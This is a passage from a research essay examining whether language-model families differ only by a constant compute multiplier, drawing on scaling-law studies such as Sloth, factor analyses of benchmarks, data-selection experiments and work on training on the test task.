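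CodeLlama looks like family C. Across its four sizes, the multiplier is between 0.36 and 0.89 for direct answers on GSM8K and between 1.2 and 2.4 for multiplication. These figures are rough, because when a model's predicted GSM8K score is 5%, an error of 3 points can change its equivalent compute by a factor of 3 or more. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence. The extra training that turned Llama-2-7B into CodeLlama-7B used 26% more compute. It raised the HumanEval score from 13% to 34% but lowered MMLU from 44% to 31% and HellaSwag from 78% to 61%. If extra compute only moved a model along a shared line on which all three scores rise, MMLU and HellaSwag would not have fallen.

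Phi-2's four multipliers are large, ranging from 12 to 56. Ruan and colleagues suggest that Phi looks so efficient because its compute figure leaves out the operations that other models used to write its training text. That may explain why the multipliers are large, but not why they differ, because adding the missing operations would divide all four by the same number. Phi-2 is near chance on XWinograd, a multilingual test of common sense that has the largest weight in the multiplication formula. It's odd for such a test to matter so much for arithmetic, so some of the spread in Phi-2's multipliers may come from quirks in the fitted weights.

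In Ruan and colleagues' appendix plots, the second component falls with compute in some families and rises in others, which seems to rule out a shared straight line. The condition derived above assumes straight lines, but the single-axis claim doesn't need them. Families could all follow the same curved path, with easy benchmarks improving before hard ones. Straight lines fitted to the early and late parts of that path would have different slopes, even if families differed only by a constant multiplier on compute.

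Comparing models at the same level can separate the two explanations. BLOOM-176B's resemblance to Llama-7B suggests that their families follow nearly the same path. The coding families clearly follow a different one. The largest StarCoder model gets 47% on HellaSwag and 34% on HumanEval, whereas the largest OPT model gets 76% and 1%. These two models can't lie on a single path along which both scores rise, because each scores higher than the other on one of the benchmarks.

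Newer models also show signs of off-axis differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is at one end and GPT-5 at the other. The component is only borderline significant, and it can't give multipliers because it comes from benchmark scores alone. But if it is real, no single multiplier could convert one company's compute into the other's for every task.

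### Controlled training runs

Published families differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what moves a family off the shared path. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one thing at a time. They trained networks of around 400 million parameters, added models that others had published, and collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies saved during training). They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one set of text against its loss on another. The resulting curve is a path like those above, with losses in place of capability factors.

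Changing the training data moved the path substantially. Model size, the length of text a model takes in at once and the optimizer settings had almost no effect on it. Even replacing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the very different Mamba architecture changed the path only slightly.

The choice of data can help on one task and hurt on another. The researchers compared two Llama networks of 417 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training, so compute was the same. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a general collection of web text. The FineWeb-Edu network had the lower loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (5.73 against 6.25), while the C4 network had the lower loss on PIQA, which tests physical common sense (3.76 against 3.96). Mamba networks showed the same ordering.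 Relative to C4, the educational data therefore acts as a multiplier above 1 on science questions and below 1 on physical common sense. This is the same pattern as family C's, but here only the data changed. The models are small, and the differences are in loss, not accuracy.

Even when a change keeps models on the same path, how far it moves them along that path can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). If an old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method needs only C / f(C) to reach the same loss. The paper compares a modern transformer with an older transformer recipe and with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced.

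The loss that remained after subtracting the part no model can remove followed a power law in each case, with exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale these exponents are slopes. The two transformers' slopes are so close that the multiplier between them hardly changes with compute, as with families A and B. The LSTM and the modern transformer are more like A and D. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents imply that this multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

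When multipliers change with scale, the choice of baseline can create or remove a trend in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer every year with steadily more compute. The design sends each token through only part of the network, which they assume makes it twice as compute-efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. The developer's efficiency therefore stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, but it grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even though the design hasn't changed, because the LSTM becomes less efficient relative to transformers as compute rises.

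The largest networks tested had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for modern compute budgets are extrapolated far beyond the data. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. But even if the estimated slopes are somewhat wrong, any lasting difference between the true slopes is enough to cause the problem with the yardstick.

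## Do families differ in starting level only, or also in rate of improvement?

A family's efficiency is a constant multiplier on compute only if its slopes match those of other families. Ruan and colleagues gave every family its own slopes and intercepts, which allows for different rates of improvement but doesn't show that they exist. Other researchers have assumed fewer differences between families.

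Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) allows for no differences between families in either starting level or rate of improvement. In it, Owen analysed 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. For each benchmark, he fitted a single S-shaped curve relating scaled compute to score across all families. When he predicted the average scores of models with ten times more scaled compute than those he had fitted, the typical error was 6 percentage points, though individual tasks were harder to predict.

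*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) gives each family its own intercept for every skill but uses the same slopes for all families. This allows for families like A, B and C in the invented example, but not for D, which improves faster than A.

### What three to five models can reveal about a slope

The middle course is attractive because a handful of models says much more about a family's level than about its slope. If models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimated slope is

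σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the logarithm of a model's compute and x̄ is the family's average. For the three Llama-2 models, the square root is 0.73. If their scores on a benchmark scatter by 3 points, the standard error of the slope is 4.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, while that of the family's average level is only 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such families' slopes is 5.8 points, so a true difference of 5 points, such as between gains of 10 and 15 per tenfold increase, would usually go undetected.

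In practice, researchers must estimate σ from the same few models, which makes the uncertainty much larger. The table shows that a close fit to a straight line is less reassuring than it looks. The table's figures assume that the scatter is independent and normally distributed.

| Models in family | Chance that unrelated numbers give R² above 0.9 | 95% margin of error on the slope when R² is 0.99 |
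|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | ±128% |
| 4 | 5% | ±31% |
| 5 | 1.4% | ±18% |
| 8 | 0.03% | ±10% |

With three models and an R² of 0.99, the true slope could be more than twice the estimate, or below zero. Assuming the same σ for every family narrows this range, because all families then help to estimate σ. R² only measures how well a line fits one family, so two families can both have an R² near 1 whether or not their slopes are equal.

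Biologists face a similar problem. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) compares how metabolic rate rises with body mass in 442 mammal species from five orders, such as rodents and primates. At first, both the levels and the slopes seemed to differ between orders. Once the analysis accounted for the tendency of closely related species to deviate in the same direction, the levels still differed but a single slope was enough. Each order had at least 20 species, while most model families have far fewer members. Models in a family are also closely related, since they share training data and any benchmark questions that leaked into it.

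One remedy is to get more information from each model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds scores from the same benchmarks run with hints. In 17 of 19 comparisons, this predicted the performance of the largest model in a family better than fitting the ordinary scores alone. The hinted scores often determined a family's scaling law when the ordinary scores could not.

### How Sloth works

Sloth, short for "skills scaling laws", calculates each of a model's skills from its parameters N and training tokens D:

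skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

Each family has its own intercept a for each skill, but all families share that skill's three slopes, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Sloth predicts a benchmark score by taking a weighted sum of the skills, adding a constant and passing the result through a rising curve. The curve is either logistic or learned from the data by a small neural network.

The formula is a "translog production function" from economics, which relates a firm's output to inputs such as labour and capital. Economists use such functions to estimate how efficiently firms turn the same inputs into output. Here the firms are model families, the inputs are parameters and tokens, and a is the family's efficiency at producing a given skill.

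If b₁ equals b₂ and b₃ is zero, a skill depends only on the product of N and D, which is proportional to compute. With a single skill, Sloth then reduces to the single-axis claim, and the parameter a determines the family's multiplier. Unlike the single-axis claim, the full version allows a family to be efficient at one skill and inefficient at another. It also allows models with the same compute to have different skill levels, depending on how the developer divided that compute between N and D.

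The product term b₃ also lets families improve at different rates as their models grow, despite the shared slopes. If b₃ is positive, extra parameters help more in families trained on more text. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate the term with two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on both barely rise with size in Pythia, which was trained on relatively little text, but rise steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more. This is weak evidence, because Pythia's models are so limited that their scores would be nearly flat on hard benchmarks anyway.

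A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), fitted a similar equation to 285 models and found little sign of such an effect in most skills. The product term was clearly positive only for instruction following (0.154, standard error 0.034). It was slightly negative for common sense and indistinguishable from zero for mathematics and logical reasoning.

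Sharing slopes and skills saves a lot of parameters. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, each new family adds three intercepts to Sloth, compared with 12 for a formula that has a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark. Benchmark scores from a single model are enough to determine a new family's three intercepts.

### Predicting a family's large models from its smallest

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 30 families, or 53 if instruction-tuned versions count separately. The scores came from 12 benchmarks in two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. For each test family, they fitted the formulas to the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger models. They also excluded the test family's close relatives from the fit, so that the scores of instruction-tuned versions couldn't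 inform the predictions for their base models.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for two of the newer families, on the six benchmarks of the first leaderboard.

| Predictor | Family intercepts | Qwen2 | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (Owen's assumption) | None | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Compute | One per benchmark | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Compute, through four principal components | One per component | 14.4 | 3.8 |
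| Parameters and tokens, learned curve | One per benchmark | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Sloth with three skills, logistic curve | One per skill | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| Sloth with three skills, learned curve | One per skill | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Sloth with three skills, learned curve | None | 6.9 | 6.1 |

For Yi-1.5, most of the improvement comes from adding family intercepts, which cut the error of the compute formula from 11.0 points to 2.3. For Qwen2, they help much less. Sloth with the learned curve has the lowest error in both columns, but with a logistic curve it does worse than the compute formula with family intercepts. The shape of the curve therefore accounts for at least part of Sloth's advantage, and these results don't show that counting parameters and tokens separately improves predictions.

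Sloth predicts nearly as well without family intercepts on some benchmarks, which suggests that families with the same parameter and token counts differ little on those benchmarks. The intercepts matter more for families that specialise in code. Without them, the error rises from 5.3 to 14.4 points for CodeLlama and from 9.5 to 14.9 for DeepSeek-Coder.

A second experiment used the two smallest models of each test family, which made it possible to give each family its own slope. The methods that did so had larger errors than Sloth with three skills and a logistic curve, which kept the shared slopes. For Qwen2, the compute formula's error was 18.5 points and predictions through principal components were off by 44 to 46, compared with 6.7 for Sloth. For Yi-1.5, the compute formula's error was 6.5 points, compared with 3.3 for Sloth.

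The Yi-1.5 models, which have 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, illustrate the problem. If a straight line in log size is drawn through the two smaller models and extended to the largest, an error of 1 point in the gap between the first two becomes an error of more than 3 points in the predicted gap between the 9-billion and 34-billion models.

Assuming a shared slope gives better predictions when only one or two models per family are available, but this doesn't show that the true slopes are equal. If families' slopes differed by 20%, but estimates from two models were typically off by 50%, the average slope would still predict better than separate estimates. Sloth assumes equal slopes without testing that assumption, and Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work. Their 285 models come from 170 families, an average of fewer than two models per family.

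### Equal compute, unequal skills

Maia Polo and colleagues named Sloth's three skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, and "knowledge" covers common sense and school science. The name "instruction following" comes mainly from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

Reasoning rises mostly with parameters and only slightly with tokens, whereas knowledge rises strongly with both. With 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the fitted equations predict the best reasoning from a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens, and the best knowledge from one with 0.37 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. This gap shows how differently the two skills depend on parameters and tokens in the fitted equations, but neither solution is a sensible recipe, because both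 lie at limits the researchers set on the number of tokens.

Cai and colleagues also found that skills respond differently, but nearly the other way round. They tied each skill to one benchmark and estimated these slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

| Skill | Log parameters | Log tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
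| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logical reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

Here mathematics depends more on tokens, and common sense depends more on parameters. Sloth, by contrast, groups mathematics under reasoning, which favours parameters, and the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag under knowledge, whose best allocation favours tokens.

The disagreement may arise because the number of training tokens rarely varies within a family. All three Llama-2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, for example, so their scores can't separate the effect of those tokens from the family's intercept. In Sloth, only families whose members were trained on different amounts of text provide much information about the token slope. Cai and colleagues treat intercepts as random draws from a common distribution, so differences between families also affect their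 estimates. Newer families tend to have both more tokens and better data, so the estimated token slope may include the effect of better data. Both analyses are evidence against treating total compute as the only input, but neither establishes which skills benefit most from longer training.

Instruction following fits the single-axis claim least well. Instruction tuning raised this skill substantially in every family that Maia Polo and colleagues plotted, and the effect was larger than those they found for parameters and tokens. Its effects on reasoning and knowledge were mixed. Cai and colleagues compared Yi-1.5 with its chat version and found a clear gain in instruction following but little change in other skills.

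In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in more than 4,000 models from the second leaderboard. They separated a factor specific to IFEval questions from the general factor that those questions share with other benchmarks. Tenfold more parameters changed the IFEval-specific factor by −0.08, while instruction tuning with a chat template raised it by 1.82. Instruction tuning usually takes little compute compared with the original training, so a multiplier would have to be enormous to explain its effect on IFEval, which would make it far too large for mathematics.

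### Borrowing a scaling law from another family

Loss provides a separate test of whether rates of improvement carry over. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected data on 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. They used the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls with parameters and tokens. All five constants often differed greatly between families, but these differences don't necessarily mean that families improve at different rates, because A and α tended to rise together. A larger A raises the predicted loss and a larger α lowers it, so two families with quite different constants can have almost the same curve over the sizes researchers have tested.

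Choshen and colleagues therefore tested whether they could still predict loss well if they took A and α from an earlier study of other models and estimated only the remaining constants from the new family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the loss of the 7-billion model to within 1%. The method failed for OPT. Predictions for the 175-billion model were off by 37% when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 15% when it had 30 billion. In the last case, the predicted model was less than six times as large as the largest model in the fit, a slightly smaller ratio than in the OLMo test.

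These errors are large, because with the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, a 15% difference in loss corresponds to more than a tenfold difference in compute. The borrowed size effect thus fits some families much better than others. Training the same model again from a different random starting point can also change its loss by up to 4%, which corresponds to about 2.2 times the compute by the same exponent. Comparing a single pair of models therefore can't establish a small multiplier.

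### Comparing the slopes directly

*AI Cartography* comes closest to testing this directly on benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues related leaderboard scores to the logarithm of parameter count and let the slope vary by benchmark, architecture, uploader, type of tuning, and combinations of these. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of the average slope.

Most of this variation is not evidence that families differ. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variance in slopes, and the single-axis claim already allows every task its own curve. Contributors account for 17%, architectures for 13%, and combinations of factors for most of the rest. The architecture figure is the most relevant because "architecture" here means the underlying model family and its generation. It implies that slopes vary between architectures with a standard deviation of about a third of the average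 slope.

That figure is rough. It measures improvement per parameter without accounting for tokens, and it uses raw scores, so a weak family can look slow to improve because its scores are stuck near the bottom of the scale. The same paper reports a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 for the general factor's slope. The researchers calculated this by repeating the analysis with different samples of test questions, so it shows that the average slope doesn't depend much on the choice of questions. It doesn't show that every family has that slope.

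Newer families also appear to improve at different rates on one unusual measure. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In each of five recent families, the logarithm of the probe's error falls linearly with the logarithm of model size. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. The steepest slope is nearly four times the shallowest. However, four of the five families have only 13 models between them, so their individual slopes are uncertain, and a probe's accuracy may not follow the model's own capabilities.

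Even moderate differences in slope would matter over a long extrapolation. If slopes in log compute varied as much as Hardy and colleagues' slopes in log parameters, then for a family one standard deviation above average, equivalent compute relative to the average family would grow by a factor of 2.2 with every tenfold increase in the family's own compute. A multiplier measured on its small models would be too low by a factor of ten for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

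## Why do some families get more from the same compute?

Some developers really do get more capability out of each operation, through better data, a better network design or a better split between parameters and tokens. A family can also look efficient because its compute figure omits part of the work. In that case

apparent multiplier = true multiplier × (counted + uncounted compute) / counted compute

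A third possibility is that the training text resembled the benchmarks. Training on such text takes so little compute that no correction to the FLOP count would reveal it.

### Better data and better designs

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how much a developer can gain by choosing text more carefully. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of ten benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They compared 10 million documents with more than 14,000 questions, then trained a fast classifier to predict the similarity scores of the rest. By default, they kept the top 10% of the text, after removing passages that overlapped with the test questions.

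The study trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. To reach the same average score as models trained on the selected text, models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filtered dataset, needed 2.1 times as much.

Some of this gain is specific to the ten benchmarks. Models trained on text selected to resemble those benchmarks did best on them but were less capable more broadly. Models trained on text selected to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, so careful selection also helps more generally.

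The best degree of filtering depended on compute. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, small models did best with only the top 3% of the text, while the recommended share at 10²³ FLOPs was 30%. A developer who filters equally strictly at every size will therefore be closer to the optimum at some sizes than at others, which changes both the slope and the level of the family's line.

Multipliers from small experiments like these can depend on the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that minor adjustments to the settings can change which of two datasets looks better, because each dataset has its own best settings. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing datasets, uses the same settings for every dataset, so its documentation describes the results as the effect of swapping datasets under one recipe, not as the best each dataset can achieve.

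The mix of subjects in the data and the number of tokens per parameter also matter. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. At each of nine compute levels, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained models of different sizes and adjusted the number of tokens to keep compute the same. They then found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions, and did the same for programming tasks.

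Knowledge tasks benefited more from extra parameters, while programming tasks benefited more from extra training tokens. This is better evidence than the conflicting slopes from published families, because the researchers varied the ratio of parameters to tokens themselves and trained every model on text from the same mix. They suggest that models need more parameters to store facts because facts are harder to compress than code.

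At the lowest compute level, raising the share of code in the training text from about 11% to more than 80% reduced the loss on programming tasks. The reduction was larger than the one from keeping the original mix and moving up to the next compute level. The best model size for programming also rose with more code in the mix, but at equal shares of relevant text, knowledge tasks still needed more parameters than programming tasks did.

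Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that replacing the transformer architecture with Mamba hardly changed how losses on different texts relate to each other. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually made little difference either. They concluded that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss should perform similarly on other tasks, even if their designs differ. If so, a better architecture would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss without much effect on the balance of skills at that loss.

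### Compute that the usual estimate omits

Other models generated part of Phi's training text, and the compute they used is the standard example of uncounted compute. A teacher model with M parameters uses about 2M operations to generate a token, and a student with N parameters uses about 6N to train on it, so generating the text takes about M/(3N) times as much compute as training on it once.

For example, if a teacher with 300 billion parameters generated all the training text for a student with 3 billion, generating the text would take 33 times as much compute as training the student. Leaving out the teacher's compute would make the student appear 34 times as efficient as it was. Phi-2's multipliers of 12 to 56 are similar in size, but the right correction depends on the teacher's size, how much of the text it generated and how many times the student was trained on it. Training the teacher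 also took compute, and there is no obvious way to divide that compute among all the teacher's uses.

Pretraining compute leaves out post-training, an omission that used to be small but no longer is. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training. On a plot of capability against pretraining compute, these models would sit directly above one another, making the later ones look far more efficient.

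Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the makers of the coding tool Cursor disclosed that their model Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. They had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. Counting only pretraining would therefore miss more than half of the model's training compute and more than double its apparent multiplier.

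Spending figures can't simply replace the missing FLOP counts. When Epoch AI converts operations into dollars, it assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning it assumes only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of its time writing answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys half as many operations as a dollar spent on pretraining.

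Two families with the same training compute can also get different scores because one writes longer answers. Training compute excludes the work a model does when answering, which is about 2 operations per parameter for each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses roughly 100 times as many operations as a model of the same size that writes 100. Harder tasks often need more steps, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out, and training with more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into the computation for each token. Users therefore pay for the extra steps every time, although the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly.

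### Preparation for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how much of the apparent progress in efficiency came from preparing for benchmarks. "Training on the test task" is their term for using knowledge of the benchmarks during training, which is legitimate, unlike contamination. Examples include adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data and choosing the data mix by its benchmark results.

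They analysed 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023. From around then, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Qwen's developers, for instance, included instruction data in pretraining. To compare the two groups at equal compute, the researchers fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if the model is newer, 0 if older)

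Here r is the score from guessing, c is the log compute at which models begin to beat it, and α is the slope beyond that point. θ is the gap between newer and older models, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to half a point or less on both benchmarks, too small to be statistically significant.

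The table shows the gaps on these and some of the other benchmarks tested. The last column gives the size of the remaining gap, whichever group was ahead.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-C, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
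| MMLU-Pro | 3.0 | 2.4 |

ARC-C and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Converting MMLU to the cloze format removed most of their lead there. At equal compute, then, the newer models were better at lettered questions but didn't have noticeably more knowledge.

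In another check, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models. Those models then scored 8.6 points higher than the untouched ones on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models originally had. Fine-tuning both groups removed the difference.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of worked problems teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. If older models catch up after such training, their developers may have left out useful lessons that the newer models received in pretraining. A user who needs mathematics gets a better model either way, although the advantage may not extend to other skills. The half-point gap is also imprecise. In the paper's causal analysis, the remaining effect of being newer on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could have a real lead of up to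 about 6 points.

The adjustment removed less of the gap on harder benchmarks. The gaps on GPQA and MuSR nearly disappeared, but significant gaps remained on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas most of the fine-tuning questions had four. Cutting it to four options reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Some of the remaining difference may be real progress.

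Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 looked better than Llama-2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored near chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar trends. Across all the models, fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between models from before and after November 2023. The area between the two groups' curves of best score at each level of compute shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that families may improve the compute efficiency that Ruan and colleagues measured mainly by training on the test task.

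This preparation takes very little compute. Three passes over the full set of 100,000 questions add only 90 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion in Llama-2's pretraining. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs without it, but at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs after training on 64,000 questions. Near that threshold, this training had the same effect as multiplying compute by 23.

### Follow-ups to the fine-tuning experiment

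Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), fine-tuning every model separately for each benchmark. The benchmarks' rankings of the models then agreed much more closely, with the average Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) rising from 0.52 to 0.76. The first principal component, which increased with pretraining compute, explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%.

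To check whether fine-tuning itself had made the models alike, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ of 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to reveal differences that already existed.

However, the study's selection of models and tasks favours finding a single factor. None of its 24 benchmarks tests programming, the skill that varied most independently in Ruan and colleagues' data, and none of its model families specialises in code. No model has more than 14 billion parameters.

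Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, showed that the choice of fine-tuning data can affect comparisons between models. When they fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its score on a set of MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They train the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding each answer that matches the most common one among the model's attempts.

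They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, but most of that lead disappeared. A version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead. Learning from a strong teacher can apparently add more than familiarity with a test, which fits the idea that the teacher's compute contributes to the student's capability. The tested models have only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 1.5.

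Developers have a reason to keep preparing for tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats the competition as a game and proves that, under current practice, it has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies developers choose, at least one could gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. If every model receives the same tuning before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks models by their underlying quality.

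### Which causes act like a multiplier?

A cause acts like a constant multiplier of compute if it moves a family along the shared line by the same amount of log compute at every model size. The table shows the most likely effect of each cause.

| Cause | Likely effect on capability factors |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Raises all factors together, sometimes by more at larger scales |
| Removing low-quality text | Raises most factors, by an amount that depends on scale |
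| More code in the data | Mainly raises programming |
| More tokens per parameter at equal compute | Favours programming over knowledge |
| Text written by a teacher | Raises the skills that the text covers |
| Reinforcement learning | Mainly raises skills with answers that software can check |
| More computation when answering | Mainly helps on tasks that need several steps |
| Practice with a question format | Raises scores on benchmarks that use the format |

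Architecture comes closest to a constant multiplier on compute, but Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers shows that its effect can grow with scale. Uncounted compute would also act like a constant multiplier if it were always the same fraction of the counted compute and had the same effect per operation. Reinforcement learning usually meets neither condition. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't act like a constant multiplier either, since in the Sloth study it mostly improved instruction following.

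Test preparation can be mistaken for general improvement because it may affect the benchmarks that define the general factor. GSM8K and MMLU have the two largest loadings on Ruan and colleagues' first component (0.55 and 0.45). A lead of 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU would therefore raise a family's score on that component by 0.14, even with no gain on the other six benchmarks. That is more than half of the gap between OPT-66B and Llama-2-7B on that component.

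## How many factors do benchmark scores contain?

The choice of benchmarks determines what raises the general factor and affects how many factors researchers find. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight.

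| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |

The number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose, which rule they used to decide how many factors to keep, and how they dealt with missing scores. Finding eight factors therefore may not rule out part 1 of the single-axis claim, which says that one factor is enough to predict scores on all tasks.

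### The early studies

Burnell and colleagues analysed results from HELM, a large public collection of tests, for models such as GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM. They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit to the data against the number of factors. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and none accounted for more than a third.

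The language modelling factor comes mostly from four tests, most of which measure how well a model predicts text. Instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) but higher on reasoning (0.44). The sample mixed base models with instruction-tuned ones, so differences in post-training may partly explain why language modelling and reasoning appeared as separate factors. With so few models, the solution also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave a similar set of three factors.

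The best-known finding of a single factor comes from Ilić and Gignac, who took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of human abilities. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a statistical model with only that factor did not fit the data well. The model that fit had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

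### Rules for keeping factors

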